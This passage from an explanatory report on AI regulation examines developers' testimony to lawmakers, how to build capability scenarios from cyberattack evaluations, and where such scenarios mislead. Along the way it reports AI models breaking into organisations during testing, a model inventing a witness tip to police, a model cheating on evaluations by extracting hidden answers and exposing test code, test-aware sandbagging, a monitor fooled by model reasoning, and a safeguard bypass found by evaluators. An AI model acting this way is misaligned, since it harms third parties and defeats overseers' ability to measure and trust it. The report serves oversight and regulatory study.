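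A company can also be vague about who knew. As Casar pointed out, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, and that nobody told senior staff how significant this was. An executive who testified that OpenAI learned of the problem in July could be telling the truth about the executives but leaving out the weeks when other staff had part of the evidence. It is safer to ask for four dates: when the incident happened, when anyone at the company first saw signs of it, when a senior person understood it, and when the company told the people affected.

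Reporting can also depend on how serious the company thinks an incident is. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models, some on the websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the government's new AI unit on the day of the disclosure, which means a delay of one to three weeks.

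Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the earlier break-ins, with little real-world effect. If so, they don't contradict its September statement that it had found nothing else as serious. But Anthropic rated the severity itself, and a detective who spent a day on an invented witness might rate the incident higher. On the same day, administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. This removes some of the companies' discretion, though someone still has to decide what counts as an incident.

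### Would they withdraw a dangerous model?

When a company testifies about what it would do in an emergency, it makes a promise and also claims to be able to keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a British parliamentary committee testimony of this kind, about how they would respond if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or the government's AI Security Institute warned that one of their models was dangerous. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said that the company would look into such a warning immediately and treat it as highly important. If OpenAI controlled the model, he said, it could halt the training or rollout, or withhold the model from release. Lord Booth-Smith, speaking for Anthropic, said that it would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence. Both men added that their companies don't always control a model that another company hosts.

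There is no reason to think that any of this was false, but it falls short of a promise to switch off dangerous models. Duff Gordon committed OpenAI only to investigating, because "could" describes an ability. Booth-Smith promised action only if the evidence was convincing, presumably to Anthropic. The agencies also have to find that evidence first, and they may need the developer's help to do so.

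Each condition of this kind lowers the chance that a developer will withdraw a dangerous model. Suppose an agency would obtain good evidence about half of all dangerous models, the developer would accept that evidence 80% of the time, and the developer could shut down every copy 75% of the time. These figures are invented. If the three conditions are independent, a developer that was certain to keep its word would still withdraw only 30% of dangerous models (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75).

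The two witnesses deserve credit for volunteering the condition about hosting. Past conduct also gives their testimony some support. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June after the US government ordered it to cut off foreigners, so it can withdraw a released model under pressure. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra before release. But no government agency had to persuade a reluctant company with evidence in either case. The committee could make the testimony more useful by asking for a list of the companies that host each model, the contract terms that let the developer cut them off, and the results of a withdrawal drill. A drill won't help if anyone can download a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

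### What is testimony good for?

Despite its faults, Anthropic's July account gave Congress information that no other source could have provided. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins, and Irregular had missed them too. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search its records. If a regulator punishes companies as severely for errors they report as for errors they hide, it should expect them to report fewer.

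Testimony also puts claims on the record, where others can test them. Casar and his colleagues could challenge Anthropic's argument about the models' beliefs because the company had published its conclusion and its grounds. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can study the reasoning. It has also signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks with its transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information. But Casar complained that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurance about safeguards on released models while it withheld the logs. That assurance remains, in effect, an attestation until someone outside Anthropic repeats the test.

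Admissions that hurt a developer deserve more weight than its reassurances, but the same finding can both hurt and help the developer. In September Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Neither admission would help to sell a model, so a regulator can rely on both fairly heavily. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. The 30% figure reflects badly on products that Anthropic wants customers to use, but the improvement from 80% also helps to advertise them, so a regulator should want someone else to confirm that improvement. Anthropic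 itself doubts how well the simulation predicts the models' behavior in the real world.

### Statements that carry liability

Anthropic's share prospectus, published for its stock market listing in November 2026, was subject to much stricter rules than the company's letter to Casar. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a prospectus that contains an untrue statement about something important or omits a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care, so people outside management have a strong reason to check the text. Laws against lying to officials mainly target deliberate falsehoods, so they usually wouldn't cover an honest overstatement in a letter to Congress.

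Companies can still give opinions in a prospectus. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can be misleading if the company omits facts about how it reached it that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Anthropic's view that its models' break-ins were mostly an operational failure was also an opinion. Under the same standard, the company would have had good reason to disclose in its letter that experiments to test this view were under way, along with the results so far.

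The computing figures in Anthropic's stock market filing gave some support to Calvin's complaint about research spending. A regulator can trust these figures more than ones given in an interview, because a mistake in the filing could cost the company and its directors money.

Liability both improves and distorts what companies disclose. The law protects investors, so the test is whether a fact matters to someone buying shares. A break-in that devastated a small firm could be too minor to mention in the prospectus of a company that had just raised $81 billion. Companies are also sued for omitting risks but hardly ever for exaggerating them, so their lawyers will list every danger they can think of. A warning in a prospectus that models might escape human control is therefore weak evidence that the executives expect it to happen.

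Executives usually have more reason to sound reassuring at a hearing than in disclosures to investors, because they may want to avoid new restrictions. A regulator can therefore compare a company's testimony with its disclosures. If a company warns investors that it may be unable to contain its models during testing, but tells a committee that its testing is secure, the committee should ask it to reconcile the two claims in a written statement signed by a named director.

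## How does a regulator build and use a capability scenario?

A regulator can ask what a developer's models could do in the wrong hands without first deciding whether the developer's letters to Congress were candid. A capability scenario splits that question into parts that other people can check. Building one takes eight steps:

1. Name the harm precisely enough to count it.
2. List who or what could cause it.
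3. Break the path to the harm into steps.
4. State the capability that each step needs.
5. Attach test evidence to those capabilities.
6. Add the safeguards, and say which step each of them should block.
7. Estimate how often the harm would happen and how bad it would be, with a range for each.
8. Compare the result with a threshold fixed beforehand.

The regulator needs an estimate for the model without safeguards before it adds them, because otherwise it can't tell how much they contribute. Whoever sets the threshold needs to do so before seeing the result, because otherwise they can choose one that the model passes.

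### From a harm to a path

A regulator could count cases in which criminals take over a hospital group's whole office network and lock staff out of patient records for at least a week. The category "AI-enabled attacks on hospitals" is too vague to count, but two people would usually agree on whether one of these cases had happened. Records of past attacks also give some idea of how often they already happen. The water utility example is harder to use here because its attacker has to reach the pumps, and the best public test results are for office networks.

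As in the water utility example, the harm could come from a misuser, a thief, an accident or the model itself, and each source needs a separate path because different safeguards apply to each. The example here follows only one kind of misuser, a criminal who has bought a stolen password to a hospital's network and lacks the skill to get any further alone.

The regulator also has to decide what resources the user in the scenario has. Goemans, Dan Altman (of Google DeepMind) and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, since the limit of its abilities is increasingly hard to find. A model's performance can improve after training when a user pays for more computing, adds better software around the model, or gives it special data. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several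 benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

A test that allows for a determined user with good tools is harder for a developer to pass. Doubts about motives are therefore no reason to reject this advice, even though nine of the paper's eleven authors work for Google DeepMind, which might like regulators to look less at its models and more at what other people build with them.

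The hospital path has four steps:

| Step | What it requires | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal buys a password | Money and contacts, but no help from the model | Police and security firms |
| He gets the model to cooperate | A way past its refusals and account checks | Testers who try to get past them |
| The model takes over the network | Long, independent work on unfamiliar systems | Simulated attacks |
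| The hospital fails to stop the attack or recover within a week | Weak monitoring and poor backups | Hospital security staff, and records of past attacks |

Only the third step measures the model's capability. The first and last steps concern the outside world, and a regulator can study them without asking the developer for anything. The assumed link between a simulated attack and a real one must be justified separately, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that the law should require developers to state and justify such assumptions.

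### Evidence from a simulated network

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation, The Last Ones, that suits the third step. It imitates a corporate network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control of the network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to carry out the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

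In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough measurement. Using standard 95% ranges, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap too much for the two scores alone to establish that the newer checkpoint is better. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment, gives clearer evidence. The earlier checkpoint never finished it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

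A regulator should therefore ask which version the developer is supplying. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributed part of a public disagreement about Mythos Preview to a difference between versions. Some people had judged the model by tests of an early version whose hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's, but Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. Developers have released more capable models since the spring, so a regulator assessing a current product would need newer results.

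The simulation differs from a real hospital network in ways that make the attack easier. Nobody defends the simulated network, the model starts with access to it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The model's initial access is less of a problem for the hospital scenario, because the criminal has already bought a password.

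Other features of the test make the result too low. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, although the model's performance was still improving as the token allowance grew. It also tested the model alone, but a criminal who knows a little about networks could help it past a step where it gets stuck. For such a criminal, an average of 22 completed steps may matter as much as the number of complete takeovers.

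A long path makes the final result very sensitive to small changes at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of them to finish 3 times in 10, and at about 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the number of takeovers. If defences cut the success rate to 90% per step, the model would finish only about 3% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, so these figures are only a guide to how much a hospital's defences might matter.

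### Putting numbers on the rest of the path

Test scores don't measure how many criminals would attempt an attack or what a successful one would cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI, is one of the first systematic attempts to estimate these numbers. It models nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model calculates expected economic damage per year from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

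The team first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They used reports on real attacks and asked a specialist to review each risk model. They divided the attacks into stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. When a new model appears, a regulator can use its benchmark score to estimate the risk without consulting the experts again.

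Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the nine attacks. They gave figures with ranges, discussed their disagreements, and then gave figures again. For the other attacks, the team used language models to simulate experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It picked a random value from each factor's range, calculated the damage, and repeated this many times to show how widely the result varied.

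In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. The estimates rose substantially again for a future system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The team found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped amateurs or professionals more. All four factors contributed to the increase, which is a problem for anyone who regulates by test scores alone, because a model can raise the risk by attracting more attackers or enabling more attempts, even if it hardly improves the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

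Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, which have no upper limit. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but they often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were more confident. If the same was true in the eight scenarios without a human panel, the estimates for those scenarios are probably too low and their ranges too narrow. A regulator could copy the structure and replace the simulated experts with people, which would require several more expert panels.

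It would still have little data to give them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion review, points out that cybersecurity data are scarce and soon out of date, and that attacks can spread between connected systems. Insurers have nonetheless pushed for estimates in money, and companies already produce them with a method called FAIR. Publishing such numbers, even bad ones, helps mainly because critics can say which one they reject. Someone who thinks the hospital scenario is alarmist has to say whether the regulator overestimated the number of criminals with passwords or underestimated the quality of the backups.

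### Who does each part under the European code?

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to comply. CSET called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It contains most of the eight steps, and developers carry out nearly all of them:

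| Stage | What the chapter requires | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Consider four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and search for others | Developer |
| Scenarios | Write an appropriate number, in appropriate detail, for each risk | Developer |
| Testing | Get at least as much out of the model as the misusers in the scenario could | Developer and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators |
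| Modelling and estimation | Set out the paths to harm, then estimate its probability and severity | Developer |
| Acceptance | Compare the risk with measurable tiers, allowing a safety margin, and proceed only if it is acceptable | Developer |
| Review | Examine the developer's framework and its report on each model | The AI Office, part of the Commission |

The chapter requires a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability and for safeguards that someone bypasses or disables. Evaluators must normally have at least 20 working days and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must name foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for thinking the model safe would no longer hold. This is especially useful because it gives the regulator a list of conditions to watch for.

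The chapter is much weaker on scenarios and numbers. Its only sentence on scenarios lets the developer judge how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. A developer may state its risk estimate as one word, such as "moderate". The developer also writes its own tiers. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, but tiers that are far too lenient could meet both conditions.

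The thresholds may not be fixed far in advance either. A developer has to finalise its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, by which time it will probably have seen many of the test results. It can also change the framework later, as long as it records how and why. A regulator could address this by asking for the tiers before the main tests begin.

Trust in the developer also has a smaller effect, on the deadline for its report. A developer normally has to submit the report by the day of release, but it may take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. A developer given this extra time still has to assess the risk.

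The experts who led the drafting knew that the AI Office would need more people to check all this. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff, even though they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. A regulator with a much smaller team could review the companies' scenarios but would struggle to write its own.

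### What bank and nuclear regulators do differently

Bank supervisors write their own scenarios. The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests subject large American banks to the same hypothetical recession, which in recent years has included unemployment of about 10% and steep falls in property and share prices. The Fed puts detailed data from each bank into its own models and calculates how much capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, the bank would have left. The result helps to determine how much capital the bank must hold. In the first such exercise, in 2009, the authorities told ten of the 19 largest banks to raise about $75 billion between them.

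The Fed's calculation assumes that a bank keeps its balance sheet about the same size throughout the recession, so a bank can't improve its result by saying that it would cut lending. An AI regulator could likewise disregard a developer's statement that it would withdraw its model at the first sign of trouble.

A regulator could also give every developer the same scenario. At present, one developer might assess an attack by amateurs on small firms while another assesses an attack by a foreign intelligence service, and nobody could compare their results. But the regulator would still depend on developers for data. The Fed can require banks to file details of their loans and can send examiners to check them, and an AI regulator would need similar powers over test results. Banks also have decades of records on how loans fail in recessions, but no comparable record exists of criminals using advanced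 AI.

Nuclear regulators use an accident as their scenario. American rules require a plant's operator to show that if the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system broke completely, emergency cooling would keep the fuel's metal casing below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The operator does the calculation, but its desire to avoid an accident plays no part in it. It has to assume that the worst possible single failure of a safety component happens at the same time as the break. Under the traditional method, it also has to assume that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figure.

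The security rules in the chapter on AI models take a similar approach. A developer protecting its model's weights has to consider, among other attackers, a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. An outsider could test the developer's security by hiring ten such people to try to get in.

Specifying an accident can also lead a regulator to focus on the wrong risks. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the probabilities of many paths to a meltdown. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the enormous pipe break the rules focused on. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. An AI regulator would do well to use estimates like SaferAI's to decide which scenarios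 matter, and then require every developer to pass those.

### One scenario, three runs

The nuclear rule about a failed component suggests how to deal with a developer's promises. The regulator can calculate the same scenario with all of the promised safeguards in place, then with the most important one missing, and then with none. For the hospital scenario, suppose that the developer promises two safeguards. Filters refuse requests to attack a network, and customers have to prove who they are before they can use the model's advanced security functions. Only the test result in this table is real, and the other figures are illustrative:

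| Input | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year by unskilled criminals who already have a password | 40 | 10 to 160 |
| Chance that the model completes the takeover in AISI's simulation | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Adjustment for a real hospital's defences and backups | × 0.5 | × 0.25 to × 1 |
| Share of attempts that get past the filters | 20% | 8% to 50% |
| Share of attempts that get past the identity checks | 25% | 10% to 62.5% |

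With no safeguards, the best estimate is 40 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12 takeovers a year. If the safeguards work independently, 5% of attempts get past both (0.2 × 0.25), which leaves 0.6 takeovers a year. Losing the filters would do more damage than losing the identity checks, so the middle run leaves out the filters. Suppose the regulator decided beforehand that the best estimate must be below one takeover a year:

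| Safeguards | Takeovers a year, best estimate | Rough 90% range | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully in place | 0.6 | 0.1 to 4 | Yes |
| Partly in place (identity checks only) | 3 | 0.5 to 20 | No |
| Absent | 12 | 2 to 60 | No |

The ranges assume that the errors in the inputs are independent and, for simplicity, that the combined effect of the safeguards is no more uncertain than the effect of either one alone. Multiplying all the lowest inputs, and then all the highest, would give a range of 0.65 to about 140 for the last run, which is too wide because the inputs are unlikely to be all too high or all too low.

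The last run measures how much the safeguards have to prevent, which here is 95% of the takeovers. It isn't a forecast, because nobody proposes to release the model without safeguards, but it roughly describes what could happen if a thief copied the weights and sold access to a version without refusals.

The drop from 12 to 0.6 estimated takeovers a year is based on the developer's claims, except where someone else has evidence. Suppose outside testers confirm that the filters stop 80% of attempts, but nobody has checked how well the company verifies its customers' identities. The regulator can then count only the filters, which gives an estimate of 2.4 takeovers a year. The model falls below the threshold only if the regulator accepts the developer's claims about its identity checks, so the regulator should inspect those checks next.

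Even the confirmed part depends partly on the developer keeping its promise, since it can weaken the filters after the test. Filters can also fail when the developer runs them as promised. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, from the news site Yellow.com, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, and a configuration problem then prevented them from verifying OpenAI's fix. The middle run is therefore worth doing even when nobody doubts the developer's sincerity.

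The European code requires something close to two of the three runs. A developer's report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities. The developer also has to consider the probability that its safeguards will become more or less effective, which is close to requiring a keep probability. The chapter doesn't explicitly require an estimate with one safeguard missing, but the AI Office could ask for one without much extra testing, since the developer should already have results for each safeguard.

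The ranges also matter for the decision. Even with both safeguards, there is about a one in three chance that the true figure is above one takeover a year. A regulator that wanted to be 90% sure of staying below the threshold would reject this model, even though it passes on the best estimate. Either rule is defensible, but the regulator has to choose both the rule and the threshold before it sees the results.

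Using AISI's April result of 3 in 10 would halve all the estimates, to 0.3, 1.5 and 6, but the model would still pass only with both safeguards. The number of attempts deserves more attention, because it probably depends on the safeguards. Criminals would hear that a model had stopped refusing, and more of them would try it. If attempts rose from 40 to 60, the last estimate would be 18 instead of 12.

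The regulator should estimate severity separately. It might estimate from past attacks that each takeover would cost $2 million to $50 million, though these figures are again only illustrative. It should report delayed treatment and deaths alongside that figure instead of converting them into money, since people who accept the same estimate of harm may disagree about its monetary value.

Suppose the criminals could also use a weaker model that anyone can download and that completes the takeover in 20% of attempts. Hospitals would then suffer four takeovers a year even if this developer had never existed (40 × 0.2 × 0.5). With both safeguards in place, the criminals whom the developer blocks would use the weaker model, and the total would be 4.4 takeovers a year. With no safeguards, it would be 12. The developer therefore adds 0.4 takeovers a year with safeguards and 8 without them, so its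 safeguards are still worth enforcing. But once they are in place, most of the remaining takeovers would happen even without this developer, and money spent on hospital backups would prevent more of them than stricter filters would.

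## Where do capability scenarios mislead?

A regulator could follow all eight steps for building a scenario and still reach the wrong answer about the hospitals. The testers may have missed something the model can do, or the scenario's author may have missed the way it would cause harm. These mistakes make a model look safer than it is, but a scenario can also make a fairly harmless model look very dangerous.

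### A failed test proves little

Barnett and Thiergart argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a test may still have the capability. In their best example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was originally found to exploit 5% of the buffer overflows in a test, which are a common type of memory flaw in software. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A scenario based on the first score would have understated the model's chance of success by a factor of at least 14.

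Goemans and colleagues describe newer cases. Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers found a better way to use extra computing on each answer. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own elaborate software around Anthropic's Claude Code for an espionage campaign. Once someone publishes such a method, anyone can copy it. But the underlying model still limits what these methods can achieve, and many of the best-known gains came from models already at or near the frontier.

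In a scenario about misuse, the testers only have to outdo the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if the testers have a version without safety training and can train it further. The unskilled criminal in the hospital scenario has neither advantage unless someone steals the weights. A foreign intelligence service is much harder to outdo, and when the harm comes from the model's own behaviour, there is no human attacker to compare the testers with. The regulator can repeat the tests after release whenever someone publishes a better method.

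### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark it. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

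| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had to rely more on OpenAI because the outside test had failed.

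The right way to score cheating depends on the scenario. A company that wants working software gains nothing from a model that fakes it. In a scenario about hacking, finding a file that someone meant to hide is close to the skill a hacker needs. But a trick that exploits a bug in METR's test software wouldn't give access to a hospital's network. Someone has to read the records of the attempts and judge which tricks would work outside the laboratory. The regulator can then calculate the scenario with the lowest and highest plausible scores. If both lead to the same decision, it doesn't need to decide exactly how to score cheating.

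Tests also measure ability poorly when models get nearly everything right. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came so close to a perfect score that the post could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had expected, using data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

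METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses to assess public models. One task required models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Developers can train models most effectively on work that a computer can mark automatically, such as coding and mathematics. A high score on such work may therefore exaggerate what a model can do at a step that requires judgement, so the regulator should check which kind of work each step involves.

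### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and had considerable awareness of its own situation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model early, found that it mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have noticed less often, or it may have noticed just as often without writing it down, and the number of mentions can't show which.

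The model was not always good at gaming tests. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, it tried to infer the test's purpose but was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples, according to the news site Forkast. This is only mildly comforting, because even a clumsy attempt to game a test distorts the score.

Test awareness distorts measurements of propensity the most. In the water utility example, the model entered the pump controls unasked once in 500 runs. Suppose it recognised the copied network as a test in 90% of those runs and always behaved well when it did. All of its lapses would then have come from the other 10%, and its rate on a real network would be one in 50. The testers would see the same score whether or not the model had recognised the test. Its 12 successful attacks in 20 attempts would still be valid evidence of its ability, because a model can hide an ability but can't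 fake a working attack on a properly built copy.

One remedy for sandbagging is to train the model further on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to keep underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people have examples to train on, such as known software flaws. This training can't bring out a model's skill at attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Another remedy is to watch how the model behaves in ordinary work. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, because a company that detects such behaviour would probably detect worse. But it said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade the monitors. That concern is reasonable, but it could lead a regulator to repeat Team B's mistake of treating missing evidence as a sign of concealment. To avoid this,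 the regulator could have someone plant known examples of misbehaviour in the developer's records and count how many the monitors find. A high detection rate would give the regulator reason to trust the monitoring when it later finds nothing, at least for similar misbehaviour.

### The path nobody wrote down

A scenario covers only what its authors thought of. Barnett and Thiergart think that listing the routes human attackers would find is feasible, though difficult. They are more doubtful about listing routes that only an AI system would notice. For example, a language model that had also learned from genetic data might recognise a biological threat that specialists had missed.

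Most scenarios about hacking start with a customer who misuses a released model, and they treat testing before release as a protection. In summer 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations during such tests. This kind of risk could have been foreseen, since METR had warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. But a regulator whose scenarios all began with a customer would have missed it.

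It helps to collect ideas for scenarios from people with different jobs, including some who dislike the developer and some who dislike the regulator. The regulator can also record every incident that fits none of its scenarios. That record would probably include Claude Haiku 4.5's invented tip to the Philadelphia police. If three of the year's ten incidents fitted no scenario, the regulator would have a rough idea of how incomplete its list of scenarios was, although minor incidents may be a poor guide to the catastrophes it has missed.

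### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

A scenario that is sensible when written can also mislead a few years later. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to test whether each company had enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large changes in interest rates. The test took effect in 2002, and both companies still passed it in the middle of 2008. The government took control of them that September, and they eventually drew about $187 billion from the Treasury.

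*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Federal Reserve economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, examines why OFHEO's stress test failed. OFHEO used the behaviour of older loans to predict how many borrowers would default or repay early. It seriously underpredicted losses in the housing crash because it never re-estimated its equations with newer loans or revised them as the mortgage market changed. Updating the equations would have been slow because OFHEO had written them into a federal regulation, which it could change only through formal rulemaking.

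AI scenarios will go out of date faster than mortgage models. Newsroom America noted that in METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months. At that rate, models could handle tasks eight times as long after a year. A legislature could therefore put the harm and the threshold in law but let the regulator revise the tests and estimates, as long as it publishes each revision before testing the next model.

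### Capability is not harm

Capability scenarios can also exaggerate risk. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full version that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The fear had some basis and the delay did little damage, but the model's ability to write plausible text was weak evidence that anyone would do much harm with it.

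Vivid detail makes this error more likely. In a 1983 article on intuitive reasoning, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A capability scenario is also a chain of events, so readers may find it more believable with each added step, even though each step makes it less likely.

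Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks regulators are wrong to focus on what models are capable of. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), he points out that everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people for what they do. He also argues that nobody can anticipate every task, tool and setting in which someone will use a model. Stoica has a commercial interest in the debate because he co-founded several AI companies. One of them, Arena, ranks models and might benefit from his proposal for continuous independent assessment.

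The comparison with people works less well for severe harms. When the possible damage is great enough, the law restricts people before they have hurt anyone, as it does by requiring airline pilots and buyers of explosives to get permission. Stoica himself accepts basic qualifications for activities like driving and medicine. Punishing the culprit afterwards also makes more sense for a fraudulent loan than for an epidemic. Unlike a person, a model can also run as thousands of copies at the same time.

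Still, a regulator needs ways to check alarming scenarios. It could apply the same scenario to a search engine or an older model that people already use with little trouble. If the same reasoning would justify banning those too, one of the estimates is probably too high. The regulator could also compare predictions with events. If the hospital scenario predicts 12 takeovers a year without safeguards, but a model without safeguards circulates for a year and only one takeover occurs, the regulator should lower its estimate.

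### Would it be better to regulate the company?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes special rules for large developers instead of particular models. The rules might cover a company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper mainly argues against using training compute to decide which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that needed more than 10^26 calculations to train. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved when it had more time to think about each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the bill's threshold but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

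They also list dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A spy might steal a secret training method. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A skilled agent without dangerous biological knowledge might become dangerous when combined with a model that has the knowledge but little skill. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight. They argue that a drug maker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory.

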